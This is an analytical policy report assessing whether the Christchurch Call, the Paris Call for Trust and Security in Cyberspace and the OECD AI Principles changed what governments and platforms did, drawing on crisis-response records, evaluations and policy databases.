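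The footage probably spread less than the Christchurch video, but the protocol may not be the reason. Only five people watched live, so they could save far fewer copies than the Christchurch audience could. The footage also spread where the protocol did not apply. Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online* reported 53,000 views on the messaging service Telegram. Tech Against Terrorism (2019), a UN-backed initiative that helps platforms deal with terrorist material, saw some positive effects from the new protocols but said that British media had undermined them by publishing the attacker's content.

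A harder test came on 14 May 2022, when a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo, New York. He had copied large parts of the Christchurch attacker's manifesto, and wrote that he first came across the Christchurch footage while browsing the message board 4chan during the pandemic. That was at least a year after the signatories had promised to eliminate such content.

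Twitch ended the attacker's broadcast within two minutes of the first shots, and at most 28 people had watched any of it. The company would not explain how it had reacted so quickly, because it feared that attackers could use the information. GIFCT activated its protocol about two hours after the attack, and over the next day its members added about 870 distinct items to the database, including 130 videos, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022).

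A single copy of the video defeated much of this effort. Someone posted it to Streamable, a small video site outside GIFCT, where it drew more than three million views. Stars and Stripes' *Only 22 saw the Buffalo shooting live. Millions have seen it since* (2022), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, traced how people found it. One link on Facebook was shared 46,000 times and stayed up for more than ten hours, and Facebook told some users who reported the link that it broke no rules. When the Post's reporters alerted Streamable early on Sunday, they got an automatic reply saying that staff worked Monday to Friday. The company removed the video that afternoon.

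Facebook would probably have blocked anyone who tried to upload the video, but its systems did not recognise links to it on another site. GIFCT had announced in 2021 that it would add hashes of links and of PDF manifestos, but it had finished neither by the time of the Buffalo attack. Facebook told Ofcom that links had spread on its services more than footage had. Axios' *Live streaming motivated the Buffalo shooter* (2022) reports that some footage was also on Facebook late on Sunday morning and stayed up for a few more hours.

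| Attack | Live broadcast | Early audience | GIFCT protocol | Distinct videos hashed | Known spread of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch, March 2019 | 17 minutes on Facebook | About 4,000 views before removal | Prototype only | About 800 | 1.5 million copies removed by Facebook in 24 hours |
| Halle, October 2019 | 35 minutes on Twitch | About 5 live, about 2,200 for the recording | Declared about 5 hours after members' first contact | 36 | 53,000 views on Telegram |
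| Buffalo, May 2022 | Under 25 minutes on Twitch, ended within 2 minutes of the first shots | 28 or fewer live | Activated about 2 hours after the attack | About 130 | More than 3 million views on Streamable |

Twitch's response improved markedly between the Halle and Buffalo attacks, but experts disagreed about what else Buffalo showed. Paul Ash, the New Zealand official who ran the Call's secretariat, told RNZ (2022) that tools the Call had introduced and supported stopped the video from going viral. In the Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online*, the computer scientist Hany Farid said that companies had been "widely unsuccessful" at preventing re-uploads and that millions of people had already watched the video. Ash was referring to material that people saw in their feeds on the big platforms without looking for it, while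 Farid counted views anywhere. Both may be right, although the Facebook link with 46,000 shares is evidence against Ash's claim even by his narrower measure.

In its study, Ofcom credits the Call, GIFCT and similar initiatives with a "notable impact" on the spread of attack footage since Christchurch. But it also compares Buffalo with a shooting in Memphis in September 2022, where GIFCT activated the same protocol and the footage spread much less. Ofcom inferred that industry responses had played very little part in how far the footage spread, and that a small group of ideologically committed followers accounted for the wider spread in Buffalo. The comparison can't measure the protocol's effect, because GIFCT used it in both cases, but it does suggest that a low view count after a future attack would be weak evidence that the protocol had worked.

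The Call's leaders responded to the gap at the smaller sites at their September 2022 summit, where they prioritised outreach to small firms and options for dealing with unmoderated services. Tech Against Terrorism already alerts platforms, whether or not they belong to any organisation. Within five days of the Buffalo attack, it had found 105 distinct copies of the video and manifesto on 26 platforms.

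### Transparency and algorithms

The Halle shooting was also an early test of the companies' promise to report publicly and measurably on the terrorist content they remove. The Guardian's *Germany shooting* (2019) reports that GIFCT and the companies declined to release figures on how many people had seen the footage or how much of it the companies' systems had caught automatically. Facebook had published its removal numbers after Christchurch, but it would not explain how it decided when to disclose such data. Twitter pointed to the totals for terrorist content in its twice-yearly transparency report.

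Twitter could argue that a twice-yearly report is exactly what it had promised. But six-month totals don't show the effects of a particular attack, so outsiders could not check GIFCT's statement that the Halle footage had done less harm. The OECD has tried to make companies' routine reports easier to compare through a framework of common questions about how a platform defines, finds and removes TVEC, though answering them is voluntary. New Zealand's foreign ministry, MFAT, lists progress at the OECD among the things the Call helped to drive.

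Signatories also made little visible progress on the review of algorithms that companies had promised. To find out whether recommendation systems steer people towards extremist material, researchers need access to sensitive data on what individual users see over time. In 2022 some of the Call's supporters launched a research initiative on algorithms to improve that access.

*Update on the Christchurch Call to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content*, a July 2023 cabinet paper from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, reports that researchers faced legal, ethical and practical obstacles to studying social media companies' recommendation systems. The companies had made "substantial efforts" to improve these systems, but the results were difficult to understand without independent study. Officials expected the initiative to create significant opportunities "over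 time", but warned that layoffs at technology companies were putting pressure on resources for new projects.

### What governments did themselves

Leaving aside laws on terrorist content, New Zealand took the clearest new action of any government. It set up a Christchurch Call Unit, run jointly by the prime minister's department and the foreign ministry, which served as a secretariat because the Call's text had not provided one. With France, it also paid for a part-time administrator for the Call's civil society network. These steps depended on the Call, but New Zealand had founded it, so its actions are a poor guide to what other signatories did.

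Canada is more typical. Public Safety Canada's *The Government of Canada's Contributions to the Christchurch Call 2022-2023* first lists funding for Tech Against Terrorism to help smaller companies find and remove terrorist content. Canada announced that grant at the Call's 2022 summit, and it closely matches one of the joint commitments. Most of the other items are broader, and Canada may well have funded them without the Call. They include 110 projects on disinformation and other online harms since 2020, and police work against radicalisation.

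### The founders' consultation

New Zealand and France made the first attempt at a general assessment about a year and a half after the launch. They asked signatories how they had implemented the commitments and where more work was needed. The Christchurch Call report on this consultation summarises the responses and was meant as a snapshot of the measures signatories had taken and how effective they thought the Call was. The assessment therefore relied on self-reports, and the two governments that ran it had founded the Call themselves.

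Leaders drew up their next work plan at a virtual summit in May 2021, by which time 55 governments and ten online service providers supported the Call. The leaders praised companies' improved crisis response and the relaunch of GIFCT. The achievements they singled out were collective or came from companies, and none was a policy adopted by a particular government. For the following year they planned to strengthen the crisis protocols, improve transparency and reporting, and study how algorithms and extremist networks contribute to radicalisation.

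### The evaluation of ten signatories

A year later, the Christchurch Call Advisory Network began a more independent assessment. New Zealand and France had created the network after complaints from civil society. Badiei (2024) recalls in *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed By Its Multistakeholder* that the two governments had consulted such groups in 2019 only once the text was final, and allowed no changes to it. The network grew to more than 50 organisations and individuals, and its role included advising on whether signatories were keeping their promises.

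In May 2022 its members started a pilot evaluation on their own initiative and with their own resources. They chose ten signatories: the governments of Australia, Canada, France, India, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the companies Google (with YouTube), Meta, Microsoft and Twitter. They surveyed each one, did desk research to assess its compliance, and shared draft reports with the signatories concerned.

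The Internet Governance Project, a Georgia Tech research group that belonged to the network, gives the best account of what happened next. It reports that the drafts met "significant pushback" from governments and companies. People more senior than those who had taken part in the evaluation sent objections to the Call's secretariat, and the network then came under strong pressure not to publish. Its members heard that if the reports came out, some countries would refuse to deal with them and relations with others would become "more senior, more formal and more strained". A majority voted to withhold the reports.

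The Georgia Tech group resigned from the network on 9 November 2023. It argued that states had no real incentive to improve because nobody enforced the commitments, and that some governments did not want critical independent advice. It was equally critical of its colleagues, saying that many preferred to keep quiet and preserve their access to officials. But it credited France and New Zealand with seeking civil society's advice in good faith.

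This is one side's version, but the New Zealand government later confirmed much of it. Crump (2024) obtained a reply under the country's freedom of information law, reported in *Christchurch Call pressured its advisory network not to release critical reports*. The prime minister's department agreed that the secretariat had received objections, or copies of them, and had told the network that publication could undermine trust among the Call's supporters. It refused to release the objections, saying this could harm New Zealand's international relations. The department also said that the network shared its drafts in November 2023. That date is hard to reconcile with the resignation, because the objections, the consultation and the vote would all have had to happen within about a week.

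In its defence, the secretariat said that the evaluation was the network's own independent project and that the network's members had decided by majority to publish a fuller summary instead. They published the 20-page summary as the Christchurch Call Advisory Network's *Christchurch Call evaluation report November 2023* (2023). Its executive summary describes the Call as an influential global convening body, but its key findings are more critical. Evaluators had trouble finding evidence that signatories had implemented their commitments "beyond declarations of intent to do so". When signatories had acted in response to the Call, they rarely said that this was the reason, which made the Call's impact difficult to measure.

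The evaluation found little evidence that the Call had prompted signatories to act, which is weaker than finding that they did nothing. A ministry can change a policy because of an international promise and never mention it. Still, the evaluators asked the signatories directly, which gave them an obvious opportunity to point to anything they had done because of the Call. The shortage of evidence is telling because the ten signatories included both founders and the main platforms. The public summary does not show which of the ten did well, or whether the companies had more to show than the governments.

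A Call spokesperson told Crump in April 2024 that the matter was being addressed, because the November 2023 leaders' summit had endorsed a new process, involving all sectors, for evaluating work against the commitments. Three years later, no evaluation from that process appears to be public, and there is no sign that one took place.

### Would the platforms have acted anyway?

The economist Bronwyn Howell thinks the platforms would have acted without the Call. In *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call*, Howell (2024) argues that the platforms themselves made most of the real gains in detecting terrorist content. She cites two tools that the Call promoted: one that Google developed to help smaller platforms protect their users, and a portal for transparency initiatives, launched by a firm that did not seem to be among the Call's supporters. She considers it highly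 likely that both would have appeared without the Call. Howell also cites a video of a protester setting himself on fire in Washington in 2024, which remained easy to find online. This is weaker evidence, because it isn't clear that a suicide in protest counts as terrorist content.

The chronology gives her argument some support. GIFCT already existed, and its records list a prototype of the Content Incident Protocol on 15 March 2019, the day of the Christchurch attack and two months before the Call. The attack had publicly embarrassed the platforms, and they had strong reasons to prevent a repeat with or without the Call. Companies outside the arrangements also acted. TikTok was not an original signatory of the Call and did not join GIFCT until 2025, but it had an internal crisis protocol ready when the Buffalo attack happened.

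In other cases, the dates leave it unclear whether the Call led to a change. Facebook restricted access to its livestreaming service in May 2019, the month of the Paris meeting. It may have been reacting to the attack, or it may have wanted something to announce when it signed the Call, which would make the restriction an effect of the Call.

The case that the Call had an effect is strongest where companies had to act together or with governments. Sandberg announced GIFCT's conversion at a Call event four months after the signing, and New Zealand's government describes the Call as the "driving impetus" for it. The government has an interest in saying so, but the timing and setting fit. No company alone could have built a protocol that connects dozens of governments with the platforms. On the first anniversary of the attack, Jordan Carter of InternetNZ, a member of the advisory network, told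 the NZ Herald that the Call had had "a direct impact in nudging" companies to do better, while New Zealand's opposition leader called it a talkfest that had achieved nothing. Carter's description seems about right for the companies. The Call probably brought forward some joint work and made it more durable, but it probably made little difference to the detection tools that each platform had its own reasons to build. There is too little evidence to credit the Call with much effect on governments other than the founders.

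### From government unit to foundation

In May 2024, on the Call's fifth anniversary, New Zealand's prime minister, Christopher Luxon, and President Macron announced that a new charity, the Christchurch Call Foundation, would take over the secretariat. According to *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*, New Zealand's public funding would end on 30 June, and the foundation would start work the next day with money from supporters and philanthropic donors. They attributed the change to a decision at the November 2023 leaders' summit to build a "resilient" secretariat. New Zealand remained a signatory, and Jacinda Ardern, until then the prime minister's special envoy for the Call, became the foundation's patron.

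Much stayed the same after the handover to the foundation. The foundation is based in Wellington, according to New Zealand's Charities Register. Its chief executive is Paul Ash, who had led the secretariat from the beginning, according to Aspen Digital's *Paul Ash*. At the handover the Call had 56 governments, 19 online service providers and more than 50 civil society organisations. The number of governments had hardly changed since 2021, while the number of service providers had almost doubled.

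Badiei argued that the foundation should define a role for civil society in its rules and let the wider community help choose its board. Otherwise, she warned, the Call would just change from a government initiative to a private one. Her concern is reasonable given the dispute over the evaluation. A secretariat outside government has less reason to protect diplomatic relations, but if it depends on contributions from signatories, it has a new reason to avoid offending them.

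The foundation is small, with an income of NZ$3.7 million in the 2025 financial year, according to GiveRadar's *The Christchurch Call Foundation*, an entry in an online charity directory. In March 2026 the foundation won a two-year grant to expand its work against TVEC, according to Carnegie Corporation's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* (2026). The directory also lists an April 2026 news report that ThroughLine, a company that connects people with crisis helplines, was exploring a deradicalisation tool for ChatGPT under the Call.

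Political support is less certain than it was. Ash discussed how global coordination was becoming more complicated in the Lowy Institute podcast *How can we eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online?* (September 2025). The United States, home to most of the largest platforms, joined the Call in 2021 under President Biden. There appears to be no public record of the Trump administration withdrawing from the Call or endorsing it again, so the current American position is unclear.

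## What did the Paris Call lead states to do?

The Paris Call asked less of governments than the Christchurch Call did, and there is even less evidence that it led them to change their own laws or policies. Its supporters mostly produced guides and reports. They also backed a French proposal for a permanent United Nations forum on cybersecurity and did early work on commercial hacking tools. France and Britain later led governments in drawing up a code of practice on those tools.

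### Who joined and who stayed out

Most of the growth in state support came in the first year. The Call started with more than 50 states in November 2018 and had 74 a year later, according to GZERO Media's *Growing consensus on cyberspace* (2019). By April 2025 the Call's home page, *For trust and security in cyberspace* (2021), listed 81 states, 706 companies, 390 civil society organisations and 36 local governments and other public authorities, about 1,200 supporters in all.

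The United States and the European Union joined the Paris Call in November 2021. Vice President Kamala Harris and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced it at that year's Paris Peace Forum, according to the Forum's *Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace*. Every EU member state had already signed individually, so the main addition was the United States.

China, India and Russia had not joined the Call when the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, reviewed it in 2021 in *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms*. None of the three appears to have joined since. Some of their companies did take part, including the Chinese firm Huawei, which signed in 2019, and the Russian security firm Kaspersky, which co-chaired a working group. The review also found few signatories in Africa and Asia.

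### The working groups of 2021

The Paris Call had no secretariat at the start, so the French foreign ministry did much of the coordination. By 2023 the Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit that holds an annual conference on global problems, was acting as secretariat. When the American advocacy group Public Knowledge endorsed the Call, it noted that the text recommended assessing progress after one year. In June 2022, more than three years after the launch, the Forum held a meeting to assess the Call's impact. In its announcement, *Paris Call Meeting at the International Cybersecurity Forum* (2022), the Paris Peace Forum was still asking how to "achieve actual implementation" of the principles.

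France's main attempt at follow-up was a set of six working groups, which its foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, announced in November 2020. Group 1 was to recruit more supporters. The work of four others is better documented:

- **Group 3** studied how companies, researchers and civil society could take part in UN talks on cybersecurity. Its chair was the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of more than 150 technology companies. The group made seven recommendations, including a more open accreditation process, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The Third Anniversary of the Paris Call and Results from Working Group*.
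- **Group 4** held workshops on each of the nine principles and turned the discussions into recommendations. Microsoft, the security firm F-Secure and the University of Florence ran it.
- **Group 5** designed a method for an index of stability in cyberspace.
- **Group 6** was to develop practical tools for supporters. Kaspersky and Cigref, an association of large French organisations that use digital technology, were its co-chairs, according to Global Security Mag's *Kaspersky unites with Cigref to co-chair Paris Call working group*.

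The results of groups 1, 2 and 6 are hard to trace. Groups 3, 4 and 5 produced recommendations and methods but did not review what individual signatories had done. None of the known chairs was a government.

### An index of cyberspace, not of countries

Paris Call Working Group 5's *Building a Cyberstability Index* (2022) describes an index meant to track the condition of cyberspace as a whole, not to measure whether signatories carried out the Call. It explains that existing indices rate individual states on matters such as preparedness or cyber power.

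They borrowed a definition of stability from an international expert commission and split it into five parts: whether people can use cyberspace with confidence, whether products and services are available and intact, whether information is available and intact, whether change happens peacefully, and whether tensions end without escalation. For each part they suggested indicators and sources of data, such as surveys of public trust or records of internet shutdowns. They did not settle how to combine the indicators into a score.

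Data was the main obstacle. Much of the data behind existing indices is not public, so nobody else can verify it. The definition also caused trouble because it leaves out breaches of confidentiality, such as espionage. Most attacks by states are espionage, and most datasets do not separate it from attacks that disrupt a service or corrupt its data. The group could therefore either include espionage, which would treat routine spying as a threat to stability, or exclude it and lose most of its data.

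The designers left it to others to build the index, and nobody appears to have published scores for any country or for the world. Even a finished index would show little about the Call's effect, because cyberspace can become more or less stable for many reasons. The fifth part includes some national facts, such as which countries have joined cybercrime treaties or set up emergency response teams for cyberattacks. Most of that data exists, so a researcher could compare signatories with other states before and after 2018, but there is no sign that anyone has.

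### The UN norms behind the Call

Anyone looking for the Call's effects also has to separate them from those of 11 older, voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, which a UN group of governmental experts agreed on in 2015 and the General Assembly then endorsed. Under three of them, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, damage another country's critical infrastructure, or harm its emergency response teams. The other eight concern positive steps, such as cooperating against cybercrime, respecting human rights online, protecting supply chains and reporting software flaws responsibly. The experts used "should" rather than "must", as the legal scholar Jan Lemnitzer points out in Paris Call Working Group 4's *Advancing International Cyber Norms*.

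The Call's ninth principle is to promote the UN norms, and its fifth, on the spread of malicious software, closely follows one of them. A government that improves the protection of its power grid may therefore be following the UN norms, the Call or neither. China, India and Russia never signed the Call, but as members of the General Assembly they have accepted much of its substance.

### Elections and hacking back

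The French foreign ministry, the secretariat and the working groups had good reason to publicise any domestic law or budget that a government adopted because of the Call, but their main publications contain no clear example. Group 4's participants were still discussing what several of the principles meant. They reported that many government bodies did not fully understand the idea of a "public core" of the internet, and that the theft of intellectual property was getting worse. Product security is a partial exception because the EU has since passed binding law on it, though that does not mean the Call was the cause.

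Canada did the most on **election interference**. Its government led work on a compendium of good practice for officials who protect elections, together with Microsoft and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research and advocacy group. One problem it covers is that intelligence services and electoral authorities often have little regular contact. The compendium was new work, produced after Canada signed the Call and explicitly as a contribution to it. But it is advice to governments, and Group 4 cites no country that changed its election procedures as a result. The group also recommends Canada's Digital Citizen Initiative, a programme against online disinformation, as a model for others, but does not present it as a result of the Call.

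There is even less to report on **hacking back**, where states would carry out the principle by banning the practice or tightening an existing ban. Group 4's report gives no example of a state that changed its law. The international measures it lists as bearing on this principle include the Budapest Convention of 2001 and an EU framework from 2017, both older than the Call, and the Christchurch Call, which is about terrorist content.

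Companies did more than governments on the principle against hacking back. In 2020 the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of companies that a ban would restrict, published a guide for policymakers that defines hacking back as unauthorised access after an attack "in order to steal data or otherwise harm an attacker". This definition lets companies take active defensive measures on their own systems and, with permission, on their customers'. Group 4 adopted the same approach and warned governments that broad prohibitions might hold back useful security work.

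Still, the group made a serious case against retaliation. Skilled attackers route their operations through other people's networks, so a company that strikes back is likely to hit an innocent party. The group noted that some jurisdictions had proposed licensing private firms to hack back, and it opposed the practice even with government approval. If the Call had any effect here, it may have been to discourage governments from relaxing existing bans, which would be very hard to detect because the law would not change.

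### Commercial hacking tools and the Pall Mall Process

The best case for the Call's influence concerns companies that sell spyware and other tools for breaking into phones and networks. From 2022 the Call's supporters concentrated on these "cyber mercenaries". A working group that included French and British officials, Microsoft and several research institutes agreed on recommendations, which the Paris Peace Forum (2023) submitted to the UN talks that November. The group advised governments to set rules for their own use of such tools, stop exports to likely abusers, ban sales to non-state buyers, and restrict former intelligence and military staff who go to work for the vendors. Taking part in the group did not count as formally endorsing the recommendations.

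The working group also invited the Call's supporters to report on their actions at the Forum's 2024 meeting. The invitation is the closest the Call came to a reporting duty, and it is unclear whether any government responded.

In February 2024, three months after the recommendations, Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process at a conference in London. The founding declaration, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), accepts that hacking tools have legitimate uses and calls for international action against their irresponsible use. A second conference, in Paris in April 2025, brought together 45 states and international organisations, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *Pall Mall Process* (2025). The conference produced a code of practice for states, which 21 governments supported then and more than 27 have supported since, according to the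 UK government. The code is itself a declaration, and its supporters call it "voluntary and non-binding" in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025).

In the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *Joint Communiqué of France and the United Kingdom on the Paris Conference* (2025), the two governments wrote that the Pall Mall Process "builds on the work started by the Paris Call". The timing is consistent with this, and officials from both countries had sat in the working group. However, the group's recommendations already welcomed the Franco-British initiative, so the two governments had decided to act before the text appeared. France was also a founder of both the Call and the Pall Mall Process. The Call probably helped by bringing officials together with companies and researchers, but France and Britain might well have started the process without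 it.

Changes in what states do with spyware are harder to find. The working group cited the United States' 2021 trade blacklisting of the Israeli spyware company NSO Group and its 2023 executive order barring federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens national security. It did not credit the Call with either. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* cites a study that found little evidence that any country supporting the code of practice had changed its behaviour. Spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven of these countries, including France, Germany, Italy and the United States.

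That result is discouraging, but the presence of a spyware company does not prove that a government broke the code, since the process allows for responsible use. The Tech Accord's members also have a commercial interest in stricter controls, because spyware vendors exploit flaws in technology companies' products. The code also requires little of governments. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins on Governance of Hacking Tools* points out that it neither prohibits them from buying high-risk spyware nor requires them to tell software makers about the undisclosed flaws they buy or exploit.

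The Pall Mall Process also lacks key countries: Israel and India, where several vendors are based, and Spain, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse*. France and Britain have been trying to recruit more states and, in 2026, were preparing a second code for the industry. NSO Group was in the early stages of engaging with the process, according to The Record's sources.

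### A permanent UN forum

Since 2004 the UN had negotiated on cybersecurity through temporary groups of governmental experts. In 2018 it added a working group open to all states, so two bodies were discussing the same questions. In October 2020 about 40 countries, most of them EU members, endorsed a French-led plan to replace both with a permanent Programme of Action. The United States and Russia put forward competing resolutions. The American one put off any decision until the current talks had finished, while the Russian one renewed the working group until 2025. The German Marshall Fund thought this put the French plan at risk.

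Support for the plan grew to more than 50 states by November 2021. In July 2025 the working group ended its mandate with a consensus to create a single permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. France got the permanent forum it had wanted, but under a different name from the one it had proposed. *Cyber Stability Conference 2026*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the forum's launch. The first substantive plenary took place in July 2026.

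The Call seems to have contributed little to this outcome. France and its partners proposed the Programme of Action a month before Le Drian announced the working groups, so Group 3 was supporting an existing plan. The group's more distinctive demand was that companies and civil society have a regular role in the talks. The consensus also required the agreement of China and Russia, which never signed the Call. French diplomacy and a wish to avoid another round of parallel talks probably mattered more.

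The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *Guaranteeing Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly describes the G7's Dinard Declaration, an initiative to share lessons on putting the UN norms into practice, as "in line with the Paris Call". This shows that the two texts agree, but not that the Paris Call led to the declaration.

### A wide coalition without benchmarks

Defenders of the Call value it mainly for bringing a wider range of people into cyber diplomacy. The German Marshall Fund called it the best available tool for governments, companies and civil society to work on these questions together, and argued that it could contribute ideas to the UN talks even without a formal role there. The work on spyware supports this, since companies and researchers helped write recommendations that went directly to UN delegates. But much of the praise comes from people involved in the Call. The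 German Marshall Fund wrote its paper in partnership with Microsoft, which co-chaired Group 4, worked on the election compendium and helps fund the Paris Peace Forum.

The same paper also makes the main criticism, which is that compliance was voluntary and nobody monitored it or had a tool for tracking whether signatories followed the principles. The German Marshall Fund proposed measurable targets for each working group and a central office that could eventually assess signatories. Group 4 suggested that states might review one another's compliance. Supporters do not seem to have adopted any system of national reports, benchmarks or peer review.

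Signatories could have reported on their laws on hacking back, election security programmes and export rules for spyware without revealing any secrets, because governments publish most of these anyway. Governments rarely disclose offensive operations and espionage, which is a reasonable argument against strictly monitoring those activities.

### Activity in 2025 and 2026

The Call still had an active secretariat in 2025, but its work had moved towards AI. A group of experts convened under the Call's name held five workshops and produced a report for the Paris AI summit that February. The report, *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025), argued that governments should first try to adapt existing cybersecurity rules to AI-driven attacks. Its consultation of the Call's community drew 50 responses from 20 countries, a small number for a coalition of 1,200 supporters.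 The Paris Peace Forum's *2025 Activity Report* (2026) also presents AI-driven cyber risks as the focus of its cyber programme.

There is little sign of work on the original promises. In April 2025 the top news item on the Call's website was still about the United States and the EU joining in 2021. The French foreign ministry's page on cybersecurity, dated February 2026, gives the number of supporters as of January 2020.

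In July 2026 the secretariat launched a separate network of experts, INTAiC, to collect evidence on the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) described it as building on "the spirit of the Paris Call". That month the Forum and France also held a discussion on AI and cybersecurity alongside the Global Mechanism's first plenary, according to the United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*. France announced a different "Paris Call" in November 2026, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

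## Did the OECD AI Principles shape national AI policy?

The OECD followed up its AI Principles far more systematically than supporters of the Paris and Christchurch Calls did theirs. Governments that adhere to the Principles have reported hundreds of AI policies since 2019, but there is much less evidence that the Principles led to those policies. Some governments had a national strategy before the Principles existed, and others have written one without ever adhering to them. The clearest effect is on legal wording. The EU and the Council of Europe adopted the OECD's definition of an "AI system" almost word for word.

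### How the OECD keeps track

The OECD's follow-up has five parts:

1. The Digital Policy Committee, the standing committee of member governments, oversees the work. In March 2022 the OECD also created a Working Party on AI Governance, where national delegates deal with AI alone.
2. Each participating government has a national contact point. Since 2020 the OECD has invited these contacts twice a year to report new AI policies on a standard form, which asks for a description, a budget and the groups that the policy targets.
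3. The answers go into a public database on the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website that the OECD launched in February 2020. OECD analysts add and update entries too, according to the OECD (2025).
4. The OECD publishes reports on implementation. The one from June 2021 covered only the five recommendations to governments. The next, which the OECD (2023) published that October, gave policy examples for all ten principles and recommendations.
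5. The committee reports to the OECD Council. It sent delegates a questionnaire in December 2023 and submitted its report in time for the ministers' meeting of May 2024.

The Council report led ministers to revise the Recommendation on 3 May 2024, in line with its conclusions. Among other things, they added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that risk causing undue harm. Under the revised text, the next report is due by May 2029, and after that the committee has to report only once every ten years, which is a long interval for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

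### The 2024 report to the Council

Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017. By January 2024, 41 of the 46 adherents to the Principles had one and three more were preparing one, according to the OECD. The OECD's database then held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, of which the adherents and the EU had reported 850.

The database had grown to more than 1,300 initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations when the OECD relaunched it in July 2025, according to infoDOCKET's *Introducing GAIIN, the Global AI Initiatives Navigator* (2025). New Zealand became the last OECD member to publish a national AI strategy, according to an October 2025 post listed on the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page.

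The OECD concluded from the 2024 figures that adherents were implementing the Recommendation. It found that "evidence indicates progress" on each of the ten principles and recommendations. It did not grade countries or name any government that had fallen behind, so readers cannot tell how much each adherent did.

The OECD was more open about shortcomings in some policy areas than about those of individual governments. It found that few adherents had mapped how much computing capacity they had or needed, and that bodies to monitor a national strategy were "still rare". Efforts to track AI's impact on jobs appeared limited. Data on public spending on AI research remained imprecise and hard to compare across countries. This last gap matters because using internationally comparable indicators was one of the few recommendations that outsiders could easily check.

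### What the counts can and cannot show

At least six of the 41 adherents with a national AI strategy had one before ministers adopted the Principles in May 2019, and the full number is probably higher. Canada, Finland and Japan published theirs in 2017, and France, Germany and Sweden followed in 2018. The Principles cannot be why these governments first wrote a strategy, but they may have influenced the updates that several of them have made since.

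National policies may even have shaped the Principles. More than 50 experts, including government officials, worked on the draft from September 2018. By then, several countries had already decided to fund AI research and train workers, and the OECD's recommendations to governments include both. A government that helps write a recommendation based on its own policy complies with it from the start, which is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues described.

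The OECD also counts measures that predate the Principles as implementation. Its examples for transparency include a 2016 French law on the algorithms that public bodies use and the EU's data protection regulation of the same year. An Estonian language technology programme that began in 2018 appears under the recommendation on digital infrastructure and data. These measures are consistent with the Principles but cannot have resulted from them.

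The number of initiatives is an even weaker guide than the number of strategies. Adherents had reported about 290 initiatives on research, 400 on the digital ecosystem and more than 200 on skills and jobs. These add up to more than the 850 initiatives that adherents and the EU reported in total, so the OECD must count some under several headings. A single broad strategy can count as progress on research, data and skills at once.

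Susan Aaronson, a scholar of digital trade and AI governance, examined each entry in the OECD database for *Building Trust in AI* (2023), a paper published by the Canadian think tank CIGI. In August 2022 the database held 814 entries from 61 countries and the EU, of which 30 were blank and four were duplicates. The oldest entry, an Italian supercomputing centre, was dated 1969, and Belgium had listed a microelectronics centre from 1984. She also compared the entries with national websites and found that some were inaccurate or out of date.

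She mainly wanted to find out whether governments knew if their policies worked. Governments had marked 48 of the 780 usable entries as evaluated, but she could find only four actual evaluations, none of them completely independent. Of the other marked entries, 27 had no link to an evaluation, eight linked to ordinary reports, and most of the rest linked to evaluations still in progress, error pages or government websites without the document.

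OECD staff replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them. That is fair for new programmes, though Aaronson pointed out that some had been running for decades. The staff also said that national contact points differ in how much they report and may not know what every agency in their government is doing, which is a good reason not to compare countries by their number of entries.

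She also found that only 41 entries, about 5%, had a word such as "trust", "responsible", "inclusive" or "ethical" in their titles. The OECD classed 170 as relevant to its values-based principles. The true figure may well be closer to the OECD's, because a law can protect people without having such a word in its title. But even 170 would be only about a fifth of the database, and the largest categories in Aaronson's classification were strategies and funding programmes. Governments mostly reported efforts to build up AI, which they had economic reasons to make anyway.

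### Countries that never adhered

Non-adherents are the natural comparison group, and some of them, including China in 2017 and India in 2018, have also published national AI plans or strategies. The OECD's database contained more than 50 national strategies and similar government-wide initiatives in early 2024, which suggests that about ten came from non-adherents. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), more than half of newly adopted national strategies came from developing countries entering the field for the first time.

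Adherents are still much more likely than other countries to have a strategy, and they report more. Assuming all of them answered the survey, adherents and the EU averaged about 18 entries each in early 2024, compared with about seven for the other jurisdictions in the database. But the adherents include almost every rich democracy, and rich countries have larger AI industries and more officials to write policies and answer surveys. There are too few similar countries outside the group to separate the effects of adhering and wealth.

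The Principles may also have influenced countries that did not adhere to them, in which case the comparison would understate their effect. Any such influence most likely came through the G20's version of the Principles, which linked China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia to the text without requiring them to report on it.

Some of these countries have taken part voluntarily. Sixteen of the countries in CIGI's 2022 list had not adhered by the end of 2023, among them China, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. Russia had reported nothing. China's entries included a white paper on trustworthy AI and governance principles for "new generation" AI. A Chinese government expert committee issued those principles in June 2019, less than two weeks before the G20 leaders met, so the G20 endorsement did not prompt them. The committee may have known the OECD text from the month before, but many governments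 and companies were writing similar lists of AI principles at the time.

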